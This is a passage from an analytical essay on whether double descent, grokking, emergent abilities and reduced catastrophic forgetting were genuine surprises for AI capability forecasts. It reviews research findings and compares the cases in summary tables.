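In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that capacity by training small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern, so whatever a model retains about them is memory. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the example they give, a model with 8 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3 family, can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. It learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up about 7 terabytes. That is nearly 2,000 times its capacity, and would still be nearly 200 times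 if the text could be compressed tenfold. In their experiments, double descent appeared where the size of the data passed the capacity of the model. The Llama model is far from that point, on the classical side, where a larger model does better simply because it misses less of the pattern in the data.

The comparison would have been less lopsided for the models of 2022, because developers have since increased the amount of data much faster than the number of parameters. For those models, the number of passes over the data is the better argument. Language models typically go through most of their training text about once, so the loss on each new batch before the update is in effect a test loss, and training and test performance have little opportunity to diverge. Belkin and colleagues had made a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes. They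 considered the classical curve the better guide there because a network might need a billion parameters to fit the data exactly, more than many ImageNet models had.

Fine-tuning is a partial exception. Developers take a finished model and train it further on a much smaller set of examples, which a network with billions of parameters could easily fit exactly. Fine-tuning therefore probably depends on large models still generalizing past the threshold, but practitioners had been training large networks on small datasets for years before anyone named double descent.

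Three years after Shah gave his view, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) made the fullest case for it in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They argue that there is little evidence of double descent or grokking in real applications. They note that the standard studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent, and suggest that regularisation and early stopping may explain this. Attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed, and the image examples depended on starting the network with weights much larger than usual. The attention the two effects received is no guide to their practical importance. The papers that introduced them, together with one on a third phenomenon, had a combined 7,272 citations by June 2025.

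The paper is good evidence about these two effects but poor evidence about anomalies in general, because Jeffares and van der Schaar deliberately picked what they call edge cases, which by their definition don't appear prominently in practice. Their examples therefore can't be used to estimate how often anomalies matter. Their claim about real applications also has exceptions. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports that test error fell, rose and fell again when large networks learned to classify 7 million simulated collisions. The effect was absent from a smaller dataset in which each type of collision was equally common.

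### The case that they mattered after all

*Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) makes the strongest claim for double descent, calling it an empirical justification for building very large models. If researchers had believed the U-shaped curve, they might have stopped enlarging models too early, and learning that the curve was incomplete would then have been a fast surprise.

The order of events counts against this. Nakkiran and colleagues describe "larger models are better" as conventional wisdom among practitioners, and cite work going back to 2012. Belkin's group mentions existing advice to choose a network large enough to reach zero training loss easily. Double descent explained a practice that already worked. It may have made some people more confident in it, but scaling laws, which describe models mostly on the classical side of the threshold, gave developers a much more direct reason to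 spend money on size. A forecaster who extrapolated from what practitioners were already doing would not have needed to revise the forecast.

Repeated data provides better evidence that double descent can affect language models, and here the effect is harmful. In May 2022, the month of the exchange, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on text that was 90% unique and filled the other 10% with copies of a sample. A few copies of a large sample did little damage, as did a huge number of copies of a tiny one, but damage peaked between these extremes. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size. The team suspected that the model could memorise the sample at that point, but that doing so used up much of its capacity.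 When they raised the repeated share to 90%, some models showed literal double descent, with test loss falling, rising and falling again during training.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a more modern balance of model size and data, and expressed the damage in computing power. At the worst number of repeats, their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computing power. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore 0.67, a loss of a third. The damage to the loss itself looks minor. On their fitted scaling law,

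*L* = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · *C*^(−0.317)

cutting the computing power *C* by a third raises the loss *L* of a model that size by less than 3%. Because the curve is so shallow, a small increase in loss takes a lot of computing power to undo. They fitted the law to only six training runs, so the existence of the peak is more certain than the exact size of the loss.

The models in both studies were tiny by frontier standards, and the researchers arranged the repetition on purpose. Developers already remove duplicates from their training text, which avoids most of the harm. But Chudnovsky and colleagues say the best public text has run out and developers now have to train on it more than once. Earlier work they cite found that up to about four passes over a whole corpus did almost no harm. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) tested more passes, using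 small models and between 10 and 100 million tokens. Test loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models reduced the rise, and four such models together beat a single model of twice the width for the same computing power. If frontier developers come to rely on many passes, the threshold will matter to them more than it did in 2022.

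The scarcity of text has also revived interest in grokking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might keep training on the same data until it finds a more general solution. That would be a fast surprise, because computing power could then substitute for new text. Extra passes made the models worse in experiments by Yang and colleagues, which is discouraging. But those experiments don't rule the idea out, because Power's network needed about a thousand times longer to generalise than to memorise, far more than a few dozen passes.

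Li and colleagues claim to have found grokking in an ordinary training run. They studied ten versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and science. Scores on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay differed between groups, and they found no single moment when the whole model grokked. They call this pattern local grokking.

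This is weaker evidence than the name suggests. In near single-pass training, a model can reach a low loss on a passage before seeing it, as the study acknowledges, so "memorised" doesn't mean what it meant for the arithmetic tables. The study also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, which guarantees that each group's score jumps at some point. And it concentrated on passages the model had learned early, which left the most time for a delay to appear. The study does show that benchmark performance can improve while the loss on particular passages is flat. It also found a practical way to track benchmark accuracy, using measures of how the model routed text through its parts, which worked much better than the loss did. But it describes how an existing model learned, and gives no sign that the model became more capable than anyone had forecast.

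### How the two cases score

Shah's "roughly zero" holds for the models he was talking about, and more firmly for grokking than for double descent. By the questions used to compare cases, both are genuine anomalies, but neither counts as a fast or slow surprise in frontier capability.

| Question | Double descent | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Who expected what beforehand? | No dated forecast with a probability. Textbooks predicted the opposite, but Opper had seen similar behavior by 1995 and practitioners already favored large models | No dated forecast. Normal practice was to stop training once test performance stopped improving |
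| What did researchers see? | Test error peaks where a model can just fit its data, then falls. Many groups have repeated the result | A small network generalises long after memorising. Many groups have repeated it, mostly on arithmetic |
| Did frontier practice change? | No clear sign that it did. Large models came first, and developers had other reasons to remove duplicate text | No sign that it did |
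| In which direction, and by how much? | No measured gain. Badly repeated data cost a small model up to a third of its computing power, a loss that developers can mostly avoid | No measured effect on frontier models |
| Did the effect last? | The explanation has lasted. The cost could grow if developers reuse more text | The result holds up on small tasks but fades as the training set grows |

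## Emergent abilities

Double descent and grokking had little to do with frontier models, but emergent abilities concern what the largest models can do. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on a particular task can stay at chance across many model sizes and then climb steeply, which surprises anyone who extrapolated from the early scores.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this contrast three months before the Gato exchange. Models with lower loss do better on average, but a scaling law doesn't predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do that smaller ones couldn't. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. One of its examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6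 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13 billion version got 8%, and the 175 billion version got 80%.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They mostly measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. One of their examples is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The largest version of DeepMind's Gopher scored 60%.

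Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as many operations as GPT-3, and PaLM scored above chance. This is the closest of these examples to a surprise in the strict sense, although GPT-3's developers attached no probability to their suggestion.

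### Ten steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
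|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the score in the last column, while a smaller one, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises it from 11% to 60%. A researcher who counted wrong steps instead would see steady progress.

Small tests and wide gaps between model sizes also make gradual improvement look sudden. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test. Researchers also have few large models to test. GPT-3, for example, had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

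Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps Wei's group had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none.

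The scoring rule explains only part of the rise in GPT-3's addition scores. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting a single digit right 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. This rise is more gradual, but the last step, from 43% to 93%, is still large.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the critique. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores were still at chance, but they could not use this to predict the size at which scores would start to rise. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because a program with one wrong line may be useless. The jump in usefulness therefore remains, but the critique offers a way to predict it by measuring *p* on small models, extending the trend, and raising the result to the tenth power.

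That method needs a precise estimate of *p*. A forecaster who predicts 0.90 expects a score of 35%. If the true value is 0.85, the score is 20%, which is 15 points below the forecast. If it is 0.95, the score is 60%, which is 25 points above. Forecasts that are balanced for single steps will therefore seem to produce larger fast surprises than slow ones when someone scores whole answers.

### Thresholds that survive a change of score

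In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in performance that finer scoring does not remove. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks at intervals during training. When they plotted scores against loss instead of model size, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

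On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a set of mathematics word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese counterpart of each. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. (Du's group used natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.2 amounts to giving the correct next token about one chance in nine.)

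They then changed the scoring on the two exam benchmarks. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until about 2.2. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error in a model's probabilities, improved earlier but was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options an equal chance. A model can improve up to this point just by becoming less confident in its guesses. This weakens one of Schaeffer's results, in which jumps by Google's LaMDA model disappeared under the Brier score, because a smooth improvement in that score doesn't prove that a model has started to learn the task.

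If abilities depend on loss, developers who can predict loss can also predict when a model will cross a known threshold. Finding the threshold is harder. Du's group located theirs by training models past it, and the figure of 2.2 does not carry over to models trained on different text. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that learned to continue number sequences, where one ability appeared at about the same loss regardless of model size.

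Chance also affects the network size at which an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add, randomly varying each network's starting point and the order of its examples. They then tested the networks on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could do this and one that could not, and the split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one network at each size would have seen a sudden jump at a size well above the smallest one that could learn the task.

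*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of luck in Pythia, a family of open language models with ten training runs at each of five sizes. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned a simple repetition task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it sooner on average. The researchers also copied a model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on, from just after a jump in ability into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that the jump reflected a real change inside the model.

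All these networks were tiny compared with frontier models. If the same holds for large models, which are too expensive to train many times, the date an ability appears depends partly on chance, and even exact knowledge of a model's size or loss will not remove that uncertainty.

### Predicting scores from scale

The best case for predictability comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula that links a benchmark score *Q* directly to training computation *C*:

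−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was under 6. They also note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But Krajewski's group fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. It describes how an ability improves once it exists, which is a different problem from predicting when it will appear.

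Results are worse when researchers don't choose favorable cases. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Details of the set-up also mattered. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same text. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might fix some of these problems.

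In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of small models and used it to predict the scores of much larger ones. The errors went in both directions. For one family of models, the curve predicted a GSM8K score for the largest model that was 13 points below the actual 26%. When they fitted it to only the three smallest models in that family, the prediction was too high. For another family, the curve predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. When small models all score close to zero, almost any curve fits them, so the forecast can be far too high or far too low.

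Their remedy is to show the models part of a worked solution as a hint, so that even small models get some questions right. They measure how scores change with model size and the amount of help, then use the pattern to predict how a large model would score with no help. This cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published nine months earlier, researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emerging abilities easier to forecast. The result with hints is a promising sign that they will, at least for tasks that have already been written down and solved.

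A predictor that works for one kind of model can fail on the next. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested AI judges that estimate a model's ability from its answers to easy questions. Judges that predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, underestimated those models. The error was in the direction of faster progress than expected, but it came from a change of method rather than from models crossing a size threshold.

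### One task and the whole field

The timing of a jump on one task can surprise forecasters even if overall progress does not. Suppose a forecaster follows 100 tasks that no model can do, and next year's models have an independent 10% chance of solving each one. Nobody can predict which tasks they will solve, but the number will probably be between 7 and 13. The average score across all the tasks will rise fairly smoothly even if the score on each task jumps from zero to full marks.

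This depends on the thresholds being spread out. Scores on Du's four benchmarks all began to rise at about the same loss. If the 100 tasks are like that, models could learn most of them in the same year, and a forecaster who misjudged the shared threshold would be wrong about the whole index. Emergence is therefore a strong reason to widen forecasts for single abilities, and a weaker reason to widen timelines for AI that can do most kinds of work. It matters more to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, because an average over many tasks doesn't help predict when that ability will appear.

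### Early and late thresholds

Nobody has a good record of whether thresholds tend to come earlier or later than expected, because late ones leave little evidence. Wei's group sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with scale. By their lists, 58 improved smoothly, 67 were emergent, 45 were still flat, with no model doing better than guessing, and 40 fitted none of these patterns. The emergent tasks became well-known evidence of surprise, while the flat tasks, which included Python programming and multi-step arithmetic, drew much less attention. Yet the flat tasks also contradicted the forecasts of anyone who had expected a model of PaLM's size to manage them.

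When an ability emerges later than expected, the delay is easy to miss because performance stays flat in the meantime. A forecaster who extends the flat line predicts no change, so each further year at zero seems to confirm the forecast. When the ability does appear, it goes on the list of sudden jumps. The Word in Context benchmark is on that list, but PaLM's success on it came late for anyone who had expected GPT-3 to succeed.

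Researchers also tend to leave out cases where an ability has not appeared. Van Adrichem's group excluded families in which every model scored zero, because predicting another zero would have been trivial. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead describes creating such cases deliberately. Its researchers looked for early warning signs of new abilities in small training runs, and blocked some runs from ever acquiring the ability. In one set-up, a simple warning sign that might otherwise have seemed reliable appeared in all ten blocked runs.

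Forecasts of when abilities will emerge can be expected to err in both directions. Abilities may arrive earlier than forecast because the model size or computing power they require tends to fall as methods improve. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed near chance but a PaLM model with less than half as many parameters did not, possibly because of better training data. Luck can also make abilities arrive early, because the first developer to succeed sets the frontier. If five developers each train a model with an independent 20% chance of acquiring an ability, the chance that at least one model acquires it is 67%.

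On the late side, loss has a floor. Du and colleagues use a scaling law in which loss approaches a minimum that no model can beat, however large:

*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *L*∞ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.8, *α* is 0.3, and a forecaster expects an ability to appear at a loss of 2.0. If the true threshold is 2.1, a model about a quarter of the expected size will do. If it is 1.9, the model has to be ten times the expected size, and if it is 1.8 or lower, no model of this kind will ever acquire the ability. So equal errors about the threshold produce unequal errors about the size, with a longer tail on the late side.

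The loss floor matters most for abilities that require a loss close to it, and falling thresholds matter most when methods are improving quickly. A forecaster predicting a single ability should therefore allow for a long delay, or for the ability never appearing, but should also move the median earlier if the estimate assumes today's methods. Published lists of emergent abilities don't show how much earlier, because they include only thresholds that some model has already crossed.

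| Question | Emergent abilities |
|---|---|
| Who expected what beforehand? | Almost no dated forecasts with probabilities. GPT-3's developers suggested in print that Word in Context might need a different design |
| What did researchers see? | Scores at chance through many model sizes, then a steep rise. Finer scoring smooths many of the jumps, but some thresholds remain |
| Did frontier practice change? | Partly. Developers now predict some benchmark scores before large training runs, but there is no clear sign that emergence changed how they train models |
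| In which direction, and by how much? | Fast relative to a flat line, by construction. No measured gain in years or computing power, and late thresholds are mostly unrecorded |
| Did the effect last? | Each jump was a single step on one task. Prediction has improved for known tasks, but not for abilities that no model has yet shown |

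## Reduced forgetting in models trained on many tasks

Unlike most emergent abilities, catastrophic forgetting had been known to researchers for decades, and they regarded it as an obstacle to any single system that had to keep learning new things. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) traces its discovery to 1989. In that study's experiments, even methods designed to prevent forgetting did significantly worse than a network that learned from all the data at once. If such an obstacle shrinks by itself as models grow, anyone whose forecast counted on it will have been too pessimistic. The commenter in the 2022 exchange took Gato as a sign that forgetting was shrinking in this way.

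### How one task damages another

A training step starts from a gradient, a list showing how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The step subtracts a small multiple of this list from the parameters. If a network takes a step for task B, its loss on task A changes by about

−*η* (*a* · *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the gradients for the two tasks and *η* is the size of the step. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a network with two parameters, and let *a* be (3, 1) and *b* be (−2, 1). The sum is −5, so a step that helps with B raises the loss on A by 5*η*.

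If the network learns A first and then trains only on B, no gradient from A corrects the updates that raise the loss on A, so that loss can keep rising. This forgetting takes many steps because the gradient for A is close to zero just after the network has learned A, and the harm grows as the parameters move away from values that work well for A.

If the network trains on both tasks together, each step subtracts *a* + *b*. The loss on A then falls by (10 − 5)*η*, half as much as it would have without B, and the loss on B falls by (5 − 5)*η*, or zero. The network loses no skill it already had, but the tasks slow each other down, which researchers call interference. If the sum had been positive, training on one task would have helped with the other, an effect called transfer.

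One reason to expect both problems to ease in larger networks is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 parameters and about 0.00003 for Gato's 1.2 billion. Gradients aren't random, since different tasks draw on the same features of the data, so the real benefit is much smaller than it would be for random directions.

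### From 57 games to 604 tasks

Interference between games made Atari hard. By the mid-2010s a network could learn to play one game well, but a network that learned several at once tended to do worse at each. This was partly because the games keep score on very different scales, so a game that awards thousands of points can dominate the updates. In 2018 DeepMind trained one network whose median performance across the suite of 57 games was roughly human level, but it needed PopArt, a technique that rescales the rewards from each game. Shah has suggested that another cause is that each game varies too little, so a network can succeed by relying on accidental details of one game's screen that are useless in the next. Photographs and text vary in so many connected ways that a network has to learn features that carry over.

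Gato used no such technique. Its developers converted text, images, joystick moves and robot movements into tokens, then trained one network on all of them to predict the next token. Control tasks made up 85% of the training mix, and the examples for them were recordings of experts, mostly networks that had each learned a single task by trial and error. *A Generalist Agent* reports that Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

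Gato's result is less of an advance on PopArt than it looks. The PopArt network had to discover how to play, while Gato copied the play of other networks that had already mastered the games. Copying also removes the problem of different reward scales, because every task becomes the same kind of prediction. Gato learned its tasks together, so its scores are evidence about interference, but they don't show whether it would have kept its skills if it had learned the tasks one after another.

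Readers disagreed about how to interpret it. In one early discussion, a reader called it "highly non trivial" that new tasks did not reduce performance on old ones. Others concluded that learning many tasks at once had become easy with scale, as much else had, and that one of the last barriers between existing methods and AGI was gone. One reader estimated that the training run would have cost about $49,000 at cloud prices, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, which left plenty of room for a larger version.

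Critics replied that Gato was little more than a bundle of existing networks stored in one file. Someone had to train most of the experts first, and anyone facing a new control task could fine-tune the most similar expert and skip Gato. (Defenders pointed out that the expert might be a human, or a program that is too slow to use or no longer exists.) The evidence for transfer was also poor. One machine-learning researcher noted that Gato learned new control tasks better without text and images in its training mix. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, likewise found that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network, though Gato's developers expected a larger network to benefit more.

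Shah was not surprised because Gato could set aside a tenth of its parameters for each kind of task. That is over 100 million parameters, and robotics researchers often use far fewer. He would have been quite surprised if Gato had beaten a language model of its own size at language. He wrote this after the announcement, so hindsight may have made the result seem more obvious, but his argument relies only on facts available beforehand. By the same argument, good scores on many tasks are weak evidence of transfer, since a network divided into separate compartments would get them too.

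*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) gives better evidence of a useful generalist. It describes a single model that handles objects, navigates, plays video games and operates software, and that matches or beats some specialised systems. The model succeeded 83% of the time on a simulated task of picking up objects in scenes it had not seen before, which was better than a specialised system trained with direct access to the simulator's internal data. But the model was built from a large model already trained on text and images, so that broad earlier training may explain more of the result than the mixture of control tasks does.

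### Forgetting in larger models

The best direct evidence that forgetting shrinks with scale came out shortly before Gato. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) took image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million pictures and taught each one to tell apart five classes, such as cats and airplanes, and then five others, such as dogs and ships. While learning the second set, a model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

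The training used no method to protect the first task. In earlier experiments on the same images, a network without broad prior training had lost almost 40%. It still lost 20% with a method that limits how much parameters can change, and 5% when it kept training on stored examples. Scale and broad prior training reduced forgetting more than techniques designed to prevent it. The largest model also learned ten tasks in a row, losing an average of 1.8% on each.

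Networks trained from scratch forgot about as much when they were large as when they were small. When Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training some pretrained networks early, so that they did no better on the first task than the networks trained from scratch, the pretrained networks still forgot less. This is probably because pretraining keeps the network's representations of different classes apart. The average overlap between classes from the two tasks, where zero means their representations are perpendicular, was 0.91 in a network trained from scratch and 0.47 in its pretrained counterpart. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap.

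The group found a similar benefit in language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, which they trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. But all these tests measure whether a model remembers a small task it learned recently. For a general-purpose model, it matters more whether fine-tuning damages what it learned at the start, and the results on that were much worse. The table gives accuracy on the original collection of 14 million pictures, before and after fine-tuning on one of two small tasks.

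| Model | Before | After everyday objects | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 14 million parameters | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| ResNet, 63 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer, 6 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer, 87 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

After learning to read house numbers, the ResNets lost nearly all their accuracy on what they had learned before, regardless of size. Among the transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, the large one kept almost two-thirds of its accuracy and the small one kept almost none. Two researchers could disagree about the effect of size while looking at the same ResNet results. The larger ResNet lost 44 percentage points and the smaller one lost 38, so the larger one forgot more by that measure, but only because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

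Later work has made the benefit of scale look less general. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that a network's width has a "surprisingly significant effect" on forgetting. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls the evidence on scale mixed, and notes that one reported benefit disappeared when the networks were trained for longer. Its own results suggest the effect of size depends on how much a network rebuilds its internal features for the new task rather than reusing existing ones.

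The training method also affects forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers that somebody else wrote, while in online reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and learns from their scores. It was already fairly likely to give those answers, so rewarding the good ones changes its behavior less. The paper measures that change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to possible answers before and after training. Training steps that changed these probabilities more also tended to move the model further in the direction that raised its loss on an old task.

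Developers had adopted reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming, and reduced forgetting was an added benefit. Reinforcement learning did not eliminate forgetting, however. *RL's Razor* compared models of different sizes and found that none could gain the new skill without losing some earlier skill. At every size, models that reached high accuracy on a set of science questions did substantially worse on older benchmarks. Online reinforcement learning is also sensitive to errors in the scores it learns from.

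So forgetting, an expected obstacle, did decrease, but mostly under favorable conditions. Developers avoided much of the remaining problem by gathering the data for every task in advance and training on it together, as Gato's developers did, or by storing old examples and retraining. A forecaster who thought that a system with many skills would first need a cure for forgetting would have been too pessimistic, while someone who extended the trend in what large models could do would not have had to revise their forecast.

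### Learning on the job

Mixing all the data together works only if developers have the data before training. An employee's most useful lessons come after training, a few at a time, and differ between workplaces. Learning this way is called continual learning. In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, his interview series, Dwarkesh Patel gave its absence as a reason for longer timelines. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks such as tidying transcripts. He rated their work five out of ten, but complained more that they did not improve with feedback as an editor would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next beginner written notes about it. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

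Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap was a matter of degree. People seem to learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. AI systems were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but were improving on both counts. He also thought that something other than learning on the job was holding them back at most useful tasks. In programming, for instance, they were often just confused.

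Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-author of *AI 2027* gave even odds by the end of 2028, expecting automated research to produce a solution sooner. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution within the year.

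The usual substitute is to let a model keep notes or a long record of past work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this will be enough for most practical purposes, because updating a model's parameters while it is in use tends to cause catastrophic forgetting or teach it very little. Patel objects that summaries leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo a hard-won improvement after condensing its notes, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He still held this view in August 2026, when he wrote in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people with only notes from earlier sessions.

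Others think a solution inside the network is close. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues this from recent research, and concludes that the path to AGI may be shorter than expected if the techniques work in large models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in being right.

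The lack of a solution so far is not a slow surprise by Patel's forecast. If the chance is the same every year, his even odds of a solution by the end of 2032 imply only about a 13% chance by the end of 2026. Douglas's prediction has a few weeks left to come true, but he gave no probability, and "satisfying" is a weaker standard than Patel's.

Patel expects a solution to make AI suddenly much more valuable, because copies of one model working in thousands of jobs could pool what they learn. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as a person per operation would therefore far surpass people almost at once. He took this as a reason to think that AI would automate AI research before it learned that efficiently.

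| Question | Forgetting and interference | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Who expected what beforehand? | Researchers had treated forgetting as a serious obstacle since 1989, but left no dated forecasts with probabilities | Patel gave even odds by 2032, and an *AI 2027* author by the end of 2028. Douglas predicted 2026 |
| What did researchers see? | Large pretrained models forget recent small tasks less. Fine-tuning can still erase much of what they learned first | Models improve within a session but keep little afterwards except notes |
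| Did frontier practice change? | Single models now do many kinds of task, but language models were heading that way before Gato | Developers added notes and memory as a substitute |
| In which direction, and by how much? | Fast for anyone who thought a cure had to come first. No measured gain in years or computing power | Neither so far, since forecasters in 2025 already allowed for the gap |
| Did the effect last? | Partly. The benefit of scale depends on prior training, design and the task | Patel still considered notes inadequate in August 2026 |

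## Discoveries that raised capability and obstacles that held it back

Forgetting became less of a problem mostly as a side effect of training bigger models on more data. Other changes at the frontier came from a specific finding, and a few of those findings overturned expectations that researchers had already published. Obstacles, like late thresholds, are harder to date.

### Scaling laws and the 2022 correction

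In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which fitted scaling laws for model size, data and computing power. Some of the laws held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A group at Baidu had reported similar laws in 2017, but Kaplan's paper gave developers a way to budget. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which was about ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. So the laws raised capability indirectly, by making large models look like a less risky investment.

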